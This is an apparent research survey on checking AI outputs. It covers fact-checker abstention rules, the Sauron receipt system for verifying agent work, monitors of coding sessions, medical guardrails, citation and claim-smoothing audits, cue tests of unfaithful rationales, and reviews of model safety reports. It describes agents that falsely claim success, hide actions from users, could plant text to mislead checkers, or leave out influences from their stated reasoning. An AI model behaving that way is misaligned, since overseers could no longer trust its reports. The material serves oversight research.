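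With the full Wikipedia, by contrast, nearly all of the loss came from claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information". The small collections often held nothing on the subject of such a claim, so the judge abstained. Wikipedia had pages on the subject, and the judge usually ruled the claim "supported" or "refuted". It got 14 of these 65 claims right, compared with 49 when it used the small collections. Some of the new verdicts may have been justified, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check.

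More searching did not improve accuracy. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches made about nine model calls per claim and got 54.2% right. Using a single search gave 55.7% accuracy, but the difference is too small to be reliable.

The study also gives a reason to store the judge's reply along with the passages. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with exactly the same requests, the judge returned a different verdict for 20 of the 293 claims, so someone who later investigates a disputed verdict may not be able to reproduce it.

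### Rules that withhold a verdict

The judge in this fact-checker fills in a form with its verdict, a justification, and how much of the claim the evidence covers. It also marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim and gives its confidence in each mark. The program then checks the verdict against four rules, mostly by comparing it with the rest of the form. If the verdict fails a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information".

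In the first experiment, the rules withheld 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Requirement | Right verdicts withheld | Wrong verdicts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | At least one passage must carry a mark that agrees with the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more | 3 | 6 |
| Attribution review | If the claim reports what someone said, a second model call must confirm that the passages establish who said it, what they said and when | 7 | 3 |
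| Conflict declaration | The verdict "conflicting evidence" must go with passages on both sides | 0 | 5 |
| Coverage | For "supported", the evidence must cover everything the claim asserts | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 14 |

"Not enough information" was the correct label for five of the 14 wrong verdicts, and the other nine stayed wrong. Correct answers therefore fell from 220 to 215, which makes the rules look slightly harmful.

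But a wrong "supported" can do more damage than an abstention. A newspaper that wants to avoid printing falsehoods might accept losing 10 right verdicts to remove 14 wrong ones. The rules also tended to withhold weaker verdicts. About 42% of those withheld were right, compared with 75% of the judge's verdicts overall. The rules did worse on the real-world claims, where they withheld nine right verdicts and nine wrong ones. Accuracy there fell from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a program would score by always answering "refuted".

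The attribution review caused most of the damage. It starts whenever a claim contains a word from a list of reporting verbs. It reviewed a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because of the word "declared", and a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states because "states" can be a verb. Both times it withheld a verdict that matched the annotators' label. This fault is in one rule and is easy to fix, but from the accuracy score alone it would have looked like a general tendency to abstain too often.

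Stance alignment catches replies that contradict themselves. One FEVER claim says that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The judge had a passage saying that the holiday does honour them, marked it as refuting the claim, and concluded in its justification that the claim was false. It then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule replaced this wrong verdict with an abstention, although the judge's mark and justification were both correct. In all five cases of this kind, taking the verdict from the marks on the passages would have matched the annotators' label.

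Pavlíček and colleagues also tested ten judge models on identical passages, using an earlier version of the fact-checker that lacked the attribution review. In total, the rules withheld 57 right verdicts and 57 wrong ones. Their effect on accuracy ranged from four more correct answers to 15 fewer, depending on the model. The model that lost 15 often reported that the evidence covered too little of the claim, even when its verdict was right. The usefulness of such rules therefore depends on how well the model fills in the form.

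In the first experiment, the fact-checker answered "not enough information" for 33 claims that had a definite label and complete evidence. Rules produced 18 of these abstentions and the judge produced 15. For example, the judge did not reject the claim that a certain film is a horror film based on a passage calling it science fiction, and it did not call a story false because it came from a satirical website. Whether this is too cautious depends on the standard of proof a user wants. An editor who sees only "not enough information" cannot tell whether the search failed, the judge was cautious, or a rule was too strict, and each calls for a different response.

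The researchers used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not hold for new claims, but the distinction between the sources of error does not depend on those figures.

### Receipts for an agent's work

Checking an AI agent is harder than checking a text, because a user also wants to know what the agent did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a checker built for this purpose. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. Sauron has to decide which of 30 criteria the agent met. It can use the 51 events in the agent's trace and the final state, meaning the files and stored values the agent left behind.

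A small model first groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence. It also writes a summary of the task, which can guide the search but does not count as evidence. A second model, the investigator, then queries the trace and the state for each group. Each query returns a limited amount of text, so the investigator doesn't have to read the whole log.

When the investigator finds something relevant, it submits an evidence unit containing a claim, the type of evidence and its exact location. For example, for the criterion that the stored savings goal is $20,000, the claim is that the goal is $20,000, the type is a value in the final state, and the location is the path "budget.house_fund.goal".

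A separate verifier fetches the content at the cited location and compares exact values mechanically. Claims that need interpretation, such as that the report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases, go to a model that is given only the claim and the cited content, so that the investigator's reasoning cannot influence it. Sanayei and colleagues call this model a "faithfulness checker", but it tests whether the content supports the claim and ignores how the investigator reached it.

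If a unit fails, the verifier sends it back with a reason. In the example, the investigator claims that the agent emailed the report, and the verifier rejects the claim because it cannot retrieve the cited source.

Finally, the investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion, and a component called the finalizer accepts it only if verified units support it. Sauron then saves a receipt with the verdict, a rationale and the units behind it. It also keeps the rejected units, so an auditor can see what the investigator tried to claim. For three of the criteria, the evidence looks like this:

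| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | State: the stored value is $20,000 | Met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | State: the report gives $1,147. Trace: the account data give $1,832.48 | Not met |
| The agent looked up the Chase bank account before it reported the total | Trace: the lookup comes before the report | Met |

A checker that read only the saved report would find an Amazon total of $1,147 there and have no reason to doubt it.

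Sauron has no equivalent of "not enough information". If the investigator runs out of time or queries, the criterion counts as not met, and the receipt marks the evidence as missing. A display that left out this marker would make a lack of evidence look like a failure by the agent. To establish that the agent never used a certain tool, the verifier has to go through every recorded tool call, since a search that returns no matches isn't enough.

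### How well Sauron works

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded tasks with 2,586 criteria. Human annotators had labelled every criterion, about 30% of them as not met. The main measure was F1, which combines two rates:

precision = correct "not met" verdicts ÷ all "not met" verdicts

recall = correct "not met" verdicts ÷ all criteria that the agent really failed

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

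F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A checker that marked every criterion as not met would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.30 and its F1 only 0.46.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron had an F1 of 0.96. Gandalf, the strongest competing system, had an F1 of 0.92 and cost more to run. Sauron's verdicts differed from the annotators' on 65 criteria, and Gandalf's on 121.

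All but three of Sauron's 65 disagreements with the annotators were about how to read the criterion. For example, one criterion required the agent's report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave only "May 22", which Sauron rejected and the annotators accepted. A receipt should let a person settle such a dispute in seconds, because it shows the wording that led to the verdict.

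The researchers also planted faults in recorded tasks, for example by deleting a step the agent needed or adding a false claim of success. They paired each of the 637 faulty versions with a matching version without the fault. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Two competing systems that received the full trace caught 84% and 74%, with false alarms on 13% and 7%. These faults came from templates, so the result does not show how well Sauron would work against an agent that had learned to deceive it. Such an agent could leave text in its files that misleads the models doing the checking.

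On a separate benchmark of real agent errors, Sauron located 73% of the errors in general research tasks, but only 43% in software tasks.

Much of Sauron's accuracy comes from access to the trace. In a smaller test, removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Turning off claim verification lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Verification therefore looks expensive if only accuracy matters. It is easier to justify if somebody will read the receipts, which could otherwise contain claims that were never checked against the cited content.

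Sanayei and colleagues used the evidence themselves to sort the 65 disagreements by cause, as a maintainer would. They did not test whether the receipts help anyone, for example by asking users to accept or reject verdicts with and without a receipt.

### Direct and sufficient evidence

Every entry in a receipt can be accurate while the receipt as a whole proves too little. The $1,147 in the saved report is good evidence of what the report says, but it cannot show a mismatch without the $1,832.48 from the account data. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, offer definitions that make this precise. They study monitors, which are AI models that read the record of an agent's work and point out decisions the user should check. A monitor has to cite evidence for each finding, and the evidence can have three properties:

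- It is valid if it supports at least one fact that the finding needs and does not seriously contradict the finding.
- It is direct if a reader can establish the facts it supports without looking at anything outside the cited set.
- It is sufficient if it covers every fact that the finding needs.

Suppose a monitor reports that an agent deleted saved records and then told the user that nothing had changed. A later message that "cleanup is finished" is indirect evidence of the deletion, because the reader still has to look up what the cleanup did. The delete command together with the tool's confirmation is direct evidence, but the command alone would prove only an attempt. Sufficient evidence for the whole report must also include the agent's message to the user, because the report makes a claim about what the agent said.

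Sun and colleagues asked for the smallest set of log items, one or two, that would support every fact, so that removing any item would leave some fact unsupported. Short sets matter because the logs average about 54,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most users would read.

Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the whole set of passages, which explains one of the failures in the fact-checking study. Two passages together supported a claim, but the judge marked each as partial support. The stance rule required a single passage with the right mark, so a correct verdict was withheld. A rule that tested the passages together could have allowed it.

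To test monitors, Sun and colleagues collected 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only the record before the objection. Eight models read the plain log and cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. Every model improved when the researchers organised the log into a graph that groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, and the range rose to 37% to 61%. AI judges also scored the models' evidence from 0 to 1 for whether it was valid, direct and sufficient, and the best average was 0.60.

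A model drafted the reference evidence for the 100 sessions, and human reviewers kept its selection unchanged in only 64. The reviewers, too, had trouble with the task, or at least with the model's drafts.

The researchers also tried their method with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks. In one, a check of an outside service passed only because it reused a stored response. This showed that the software could handle a response, but was not enough to show that the live connection worked. Codex told the user this when it used the method, but didn't mention it otherwise. Because there were only five tasks and they were not picked at random, they show that the method can make this difference but not how often it would.

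### A guardrail for medical answers

In medicine, whether evidence is sufficient also depends on the patient. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a guardrail, a model that labels another system's medical answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gives a reason. It follows three stages adapted from evidence-based medicine: acquire the relevant facts and sources, appraise whether they are credible and fit the case, and apply them to reach a verdict.

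In one example, an answer recommends a statin and cites guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force. The patient's LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, but the guidance excludes patients with levels above 190. The correct label is "Unsafe" because the cited guidance does not apply, though a statin may still be the right treatment. A doctor who saw the label without that reason might withhold a useful drug instead of looking for guidance that fits.

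MedGuard is also supposed to choose "Unsafe" when information is missing or contradictory and a serious concern remains unresolved. This is cautious, but the same label can then stand for a dangerous dose or a missing blood test.

On a benchmark of 14,588 answers, the largest version of MedGuard averaged an F1 of 87.4 out of 100, the highest of the models tested. Physicians checked samples of the benchmark's labels and found 96% to 99% of them correct. However, MedGuard did much worse on the questions closest to the pharmacist's. Its F1 was 59.1 for drug interactions and 63.1 for drugs that a patient's condition rules out, where random guessing would score about 50. The other models also did poorly on these questions.

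Those scores cover only the labels. For the evidence, the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* lists three further measures: evidence-supported consistency, source traceability and the quality of rationales that apply a rule. It reports improvements on all three across model sizes. Separate measures are necessary because a model can learn to pick the right label without learning to interpret evidence. One of MedGuard's teacher models was trained to search for medical evidence. The last stage of its training gave a large reward for a correct answer and a small bonus for searching at all, but nothing for interpreting the results well. An earlier stage also checked that conclusions agreed with the evidence.

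MedGuard's final output contains only the label and the reason. The reason should refer to the relevant facts and sources, but the format does not require a quotation. The reason alone is therefore a rationale, and a pharmacist who wanted to verify it might have to find the supporting passage herself.

### Rationales from a logic solver

Another medical design lets a language model read the documents but not make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. It works as follows:

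1. A language model turns the trial's entry criteria into separate conditions, each with a link to the text it came from.
2. The model looks up each condition in the patient's record. It marks the value as observed, imputed (filled in under a stated policy for missing data) or unresolved.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, decides whether the patient is eligible.
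4. A related solver finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision. VERDICT's developers call the conditions in question "pivotal".
5. A language model puts the result into words.

A clinical trial might require stage IV cancer and adequate kidney function. Suppose a patient's record shows stage III cancer and contains no kidney test. The solver finds her ineligible, with cancer stage as the pivotal condition. She would qualify if the cancer progressed to stage IV, assuming her kidneys work well enough. The rationale includes that assumption, so her doctor knows which test to order.

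When a value is missing, the solver assumes one that would make the patient eligible, if one exists. Missing information therefore counts in the patient's favour, whereas in MedGuard it counts against the answer. Both defaults can be sensible, because a doctor can still order the missing test before enrolling a patient, but a person may act on an unsafe answer immediately. Anyone reading a verdict from either system needs to know which default it uses.

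VERDICT bases its explanation on the derivation that produced the decision, which avoids a common weakness of rationales. Its developers also prove that changing the pivotal conditions always reverses the decision. The proof covers only the formal version of the case, not the documents or the final wording of the explanation. If the language model misread "stage III" as "stage IV", the solver would work correctly but derive a wrong verdict. The explanation would be faithful to the derivation, but the patient's record would not support it. A doctor could catch the error by comparing the listed value with the record. Writing the final explanation could also introduce errors.

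The developers tested VERDICT on 552 pairs of patients and trials from one benchmark and 363 from another. It was more accurate than the other systems on both and applied its policies with perfect consistency. The labels for the 552 pairs came from a panel of five AI judges, and a clinician checked a subset, so accuracy on that benchmark partly measures agreement with another language model. The second benchmark had official eligibility judgements.

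Clinicians preferred VERDICT's rationales to those of the alternatives. But neither this preference nor the usefulness ratings in Warren and colleagues' experiment show whether people make better decisions. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many eligibility errors clinicians catch with and without VERDICT's rationales.

None of these five studies from 2026 made such a comparison, and a benefit may be harder to find as checkers become more accurate. Sauron agreed with the annotators on 2,521 criteria and disagreed on 65. Even if Sauron was wrong in all 65 disagreements, people who read every receipt would improve the results only if they were at least about 39 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. Someone who opens a receipt only when a verdict is in dispute is more likely to improve the results.

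## Audits of whether cited evidence and stated reasons support the verdict

Most people see only links in a chatbot's answer or a sentence or two of reasons, never a stored record like Sauron's receipts. Neither the links nor the reasons come with any guarantee, and researchers have audited both. They audit a citation by comparing the claim with the source, usually without needing access to the system that wrote the answer. To audit a stated reason, they often have to change something and run the system again, because a convincing reason may have played no part in the verdict.

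### Counting citations

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each chatbot answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC articles in six languages. The chatbots could search the web, and the researchers told them to cite any sources they consulted.

| Chatbot | Answers with a citation | Correct answers |
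|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

GPT-5 cited a source in nearly every answer, yet it made more than twice as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro, which cited least often. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31. With only six chatbots, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically reliable, so a moderate link remains possible. The table compares whole chatbots, so it can't show whether one chatbot's answers are more accurate when they come with a citation. But someone who picked a chatbot by how often it cites could easily end up with a less accurate one.

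The audit is more informative about why answers were wrong. Three AI models classified the causes of the 1,497 errors by majority vote. In 39%, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 33%, it accurately reported a source that was on the right topic but gave different details. For example, according to a BBC Hindi article, Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbot used the figure of 10–12% from English-language maritime sites.

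A user who followed a link to one of those sites would find the figure there and probably feel reassured. To notice a problem, she would have to compare the figure with a second source and work out what each source had counted. Checking the cited page is more useful for rarer errors, such as the 3% in which the chatbot found the right source but misread it.

All these accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions. On questions from one later day, the chatbots' average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when they had to answer in their own words.

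### Hiding citations and recovering them

Another test examines whether a citation belongs to the sentence it follows. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, gave language models 100 political claims, each with the correct verdict and numbered evidence passages. The models wrote explanations that cited the passages by number. The test then had three steps:

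1. The researchers picked one passage and deleted its number from the explanation.
2. Annotators read the passage and the whole explanation, and marked every sentence that should cite the passage.
3. The researchers compared the marked sentences with those that had originally cited it.

One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar every time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. Passage 9 stated that Facebook does not make donations based on shares. If the explanation cited passage 9 after a sentence about donations, annotators should easily identify that sentence. If the citation came after a sentence about how scammers profit, annotators would probably choose a different sentence, and the score would fall.

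Annotators need the whole explanation because many sentences make little sense alone. For example, a reader who sees only "Such posts are typically part of a long-running scam" can't tell which posts are meant. Programs that compare one sentence with one passage miss this context, and they agreed with the human annotators less than language models did.

GPT-4 had the best score, an F1 of 0.74, when it chose its own passages. Llama 2 scored 0.49. The researchers then used GPT-4 as an annotator to check every citation. It rated 31% of GPT-4's own explanations as fully attributed when people had selected the passages, and 9% when GPT-4 had selected them. These shares depend heavily on the annotator, since GPT-3.5 gave 66% for the human-selected passages. An explanation also needed an F1 of only 0.6 to count as "fully attributed", which is a lenient threshold.

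A low score doesn't always mean a citation was wrong. A passage may fit two sentences even though the model cited it after only one. The models also had to use every passage, including any that had no natural place in the explanation. They are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method would work on newer models.

### Conclusions that go further than their sources

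Every citation in a report can be in the right place while the report's conclusion is still too strong. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied this problem in research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if it meets three conditions:

- It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
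- Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
- As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

A report by Google's Gemini Deep Research on how self-driving cars can resist fake satellite signals concluded that if a car also uses motion sensors and laser maps, even a perfect fake "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". The cited documents showed that combining sensors helps a lot, but they also described delays and cases in which the defence failed.

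To measure smoothing, the researchers built a process that runs mostly on small AI models:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges intact.
2. One agent searches every cited document for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model groups the findings by topic, so that evidence on the same point appears together.
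4. A larger AI judge, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 by the smallest correction that would make it fit the evidence.

A score of 1 means no correction is needed, 2 means adding a caveat, and 3 means changing the claim's scope or certainty. A score of 4 means making the conclusion much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 means replacing it.

The researchers tested seven systems on 125 questions in four sets. They also recorded how many of its cited links each system had opened. The ranges below cover the four sets.

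| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Cited links opened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 9–19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 0.2–2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 1.1–3.5% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 59–69% | 0–0.5% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55–73% | 29–74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | Unknown |

Most of these conclusions scored 3, meaning they were right in direction but overstated. The share scoring 4 or 5 was 1–3% for Sol and 22–35% for Gemini.

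The ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims, and one of them served as the reference annotator. The reference annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, though the judge was within one point on 93% of all the claims. In this sample, the gap in average score between Luna, the best of the three systems, and Gemini, the worst, was 0.75 points by the annotator's scores and 1.33 points by the judge's.

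A system that never opened a linked page may still have read part of it, because search results can include text from the page. For Luna, these excerpts had a median length of 585 characters, about a paragraph. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much of each page Sonnet and Opus had received. QUEST opened the most links, but a separate model read the pages and passed on only selected extracts. Gemini Deep Research does not show any of its browsing steps.

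The table can't show whether reading more of the sources would reduce smoothing, because the systems differ in many other ways. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this directly with Luna and Sonnet on 61 questions. They supplied the full text of the documents from the original reports, added instructions to keep conclusions within the evidence, or did both.

| Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet |
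|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped somewhat on its own, and together they more than halved the problem. An agent that has seen only a paragraph of a source may miss limits described further down, however careful it is.

### Testing a stated reason

Readers can check citations against their sources, but a rationale is also an implicit claim about how the system reached its verdict. Researchers test that claim by planting a cue. For example, a hospital could give its checker the same answer about a dose twice, once with a gold star beside it. If the star's presence changes the verdict from "unsupported" to "supported", and does so again in repeated tests, the star must have influenced the verdict. A rationale that mentions only the prescribing information is then unfaithful,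 because it omits that influence.

If the verdict stays the same, the test shows only that this cue made no difference to this answer. The rationale might still leave out some other influence.

Researchers first used such tests on chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) traces this history. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

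Tapwal and colleagues adapted the idea to AI judges. Five freely available models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries of a document. They chose the better one or declared a tie, and gave a short explanation. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. The researchers kept the texts fixed and changed the labels:

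| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Labels presenting one summary as a language model's work and the other as the work of older software |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible badges that carried no information |
| Reveal-after | The swapped labels, followed by the original ones after the first verdict |

Where one model had written both summaries, "Truth" and "Flip" are just names for the two ways of arranging the labels.

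The main measure compares each condition with Blind:

label anchoring = shift towards the verdict the label favours ÷ total shift towards either summary or a tie

A score of 1 means that every verdict that changed moved toward the label. The score does not measure how many verdicts changed, so a judge could score 1 even if only three in 100 did.

All five judges scored 1.00 in the Truth condition, and three of them scored about 1.00 with placebo badges. But all five scored about 0 in the Flip condition. A judge that trusted the labels would have followed them in both conditions, so the labels seem to have affected the verdicts without steering them consistently.

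In the Reveal-after condition, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts when they saw the original labels, a high rate for near-identical summaries. None of the conditions asked judges to reconsider without new labels, so some of the changes may come from being asked twice.

The explanations changed too, even when the verdict did not. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), explanations written with and without labels differed by 0.75–0.81. This figure is hard to interpret because the same measure gave 0.08–0.28 in the study's other tests. Another measure is clearer. Mistral's explanations used language that matched the label about 43% of the time, compared with 25–35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three models.

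Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 4–11% of verdicts towards the padded version, and 30–55% of the explanations used language that fitted the cue. When a judge favours a summary for its length, its explanation can plausibly cite detail instead. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had a similar effect.

Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made them more vulnerable to padding, with shifts of 9–14%. Making them first write notes with quotations, then score only from those notes, cut the shift to 2% or less. Judges that worked this way also declared ties in 82–94% of unlabelled comparisons. Ties were sensible for near-identical summaries, but they might be a fault when one summary is better.

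The study shows that irrelevant information can change both verdicts and reasons, but it did not check whether the explanations mentioned the labels' influence, which is the last step of the gold-star test. It also reports no confidence intervals and covers only one task and small models, so larger judges may do better.

### Reasons for safety verdicts

Elbakian and Carton also tested quoted evidence on content moderation, using 300 Wikipedia comments, some of them personal attacks. GPT-4's quotations scored 0.85 for overlap with the annotators' evidence when its label was right and 0.15 when the label was wrong. Gemini 1.5's scores were almost the same.

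That gap is much larger than the one on health questions, but part of it comes from how the evidence was scored. Annotators marked passages only in comments they considered attacks, so when a model mistook a harmless comment for an attack, anything it quoted counted as bad evidence. A human moderator doesn't have the annotators' answers, so she has to judge the quoted words herself. Quotations don't help her with attacks the model missed, because the model quotes nothing when it finds nothing wrong.

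Quotations explain one decision at a time, but *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to summarise everything an AI judge treats as harmful. The method starts with single verdicts. For example, one judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. A second model suggests reasons for and against the label, such as the violent wording and the cooking context. Another program finds the words that most affected the verdict, and the method drops any reason that doesn't fit them. It then merges similar reasons from many verdicts into general rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y".

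The researchers tested the rules on two judges and seven sets of prompts. The rules gave the same verdict as the judge in 71–98% of cases for Granite Guardian and 57–97% for LlamaGuard. Some of the highest figures come from sets that contain only harmful prompts, where a single rule that called everything harmful would also do well. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, agreement was 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for LlamaGuard. Gajcin and colleagues call the rules faithful because of this agreement. This is a weaker property than faithfulness in the sense used so far, since rules can predict a judge's verdicts without describing how the judge reaches them.

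Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues predicted the judge's verdict on ten prompts, using rules from either this method or an older one based on single words. They got 60% right with the new rules and 58% with the old ones, when guessing would give about 50%. The difference between the two sets of rules was not statistically reliable, and no group worked without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped. The researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

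An explanation can also be true and easy to understand, yet useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Their assets are above the limit and they own a suitable home, either of which rules them out. A language model correctly tells them that they were refused because of their assets. If they reduce their assets and apply again, they will be refused because of the home.

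Arunkumar calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation has it if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the person's request stays the same. When several independent reasons each justify a refusal, the explanation must cite at least one fact from each, so the family needs to hear about both the assets and the home. If all the reasons depended on one shared fact, citing that fact would be enough.

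He tested 20 language models on refusals from seven rule systems, including rules for food assistance, student aid and access to software. The rules made the decisions, and the models only explained them. Where several reasons applied, the share of explanations with recourse validity was:

- 23–70% for small open models
- 44–97% for larger open models
- 92–99% for leading commercial models

Even the commercial models fell to an average of 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

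AI judges identified explanations without recourse more reliably when Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would work than when he asked whether its reasons were correct. On correctness, three judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a high rating. The chance that a judge rated a randomly chosen explanation with recourse above one without it was 56–62%, where 50% is guessing. When he asked whether acting on the explanation would work, that chance was 97% for GPT-6 Luna, 92% for Gemma and 67% for Qwen.

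Telling the models to list every rule behind the refusal raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. But recourse validity is a generous standard, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. Making the exact changes that three small models recommended reversed the decision in only 17–21% of cases.

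The cases were artificial and the rules were simplified, so these rates don't show how often real applicants get bad advice. They also don't apply directly to a chatbot that refuses a request as unsafe, because such refusals rarely follow from written rules that a program can check.

### What a reader can detect

Some of these failures are visible to anyone with the explanation and its sources, while others leave no sign in either.

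| Failure | What a reader needs to detect it |
|---|---|
| A citation follows the wrong sentence | The explanation and the cited passage |
| A quotation doesn't justify a safety label | The quotation, its context and the moderation rules |
| A conclusion is stronger than its sources | The full text of the cited documents |
| An answer comes from a source that measures something slightly different | Usually a second source |
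| A system cites a page without having read the relevant part | A trace that includes the text it received |
| A refusal gives only one of several reasons | The complete rules and the facts of the case |
| A rationale leaves out something that changed the verdict | A way to rerun the system with altered inputs |

Even when a reader could in principle detect a failure, finding it can take far too long. For one set of questions, the documents behind a typical Gemini report contained about 255,000 words, which would take 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Singha Roy and colleagues' process extracted evidence that was only a tenth to a fifth as long as the full documents, but a reader who relies on it has to trust the models that selected it.

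Anyone who can submit inputs to a checker and read the results can plant a cue, even without access to the model's internal parameters. A hospital that has bought a checker can therefore run the test, but a pharmacist who has only a single saved verdict can't. The hospital would need to repeat each test, because Pavlíček and colleagues' judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests. The test also detects only the influences that somebody thinks to look for, so a checker whose verdicts aren't affected by gold stars may still rate longer answers more highly.

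## Reviews of the evidence behind claims that a whole model is safe

A hospital can test a checker for hidden influences by changing its inputs, but it has no practical way to find out whether a new general-purpose model could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers test for such dangers before they release a model, then publish some of the results and a verdict in a model report. Since 2025, outside researchers have reviewed these reports. They mostly assess whether the published results justify the verdict, without testing the model themselves.

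### From test result to verdict

A developer gets from a test to a verdict in five steps:

1. Choose a task, such as a set of questions about virology experiments.
2. Try to bring out everything the model can do on the task, for example by giving it tools, several attempts, or training that stops it refusing. Testers call this elicitation.
3. Calculate a score.
4. Compare the score with a threshold, such as the average score of human experts.
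5. Infer from the comparison how much the model could help someone do harm.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their main example is a science test whose results people use to make inflated claims about AI reasoning. Safety verdicts risk the opposite mistake of underestimating a model's abilities. The developer has to show that a model can't do something, but if testers don't try hard enough to draw out an ability, the model looks the same as one that lacks it.

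A company can reach a reassuring verdict even when its model scores high on a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model gave a score of 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. o3 did at least as well as human experts on this test and two others, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman's June 2025 review for AI Lab Watch. Yet OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices real help with making known biological threats but had not reached that point, so o3 stayed below the company's "high" risk threshold.

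The score and the verdict can both be right, because answering questions about a protocol is easier than carrying it out, and a novice may lack the materials or skill to use good advice. But OpenAI did not give this or any other reason why o3 fell short of the threshold, and it did not say what results would have changed its verdict. A reader can't tell whether a score of 75% would have crossed the threshold, or whether this test influenced the verdict.

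### Reviews of the spring 2025 reports

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at other companies. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" get people past the main obstacles to making such weapons. Its published evidence was the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need its stronger safeguards against bioweapons. It published many scores and thresholds but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its judgment. It also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, a larger model that it thought might be dangerous, but a model less capable than Opus 4 could still be dangerous.

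The verdicts on hacking had the same problem. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, but it did not say how many they would have to solve to count as sufficient. One of its systems had solved 70% of them without using the internet. DeepMind also gave no threshold, but its scores were low enough to make its verdict believable.

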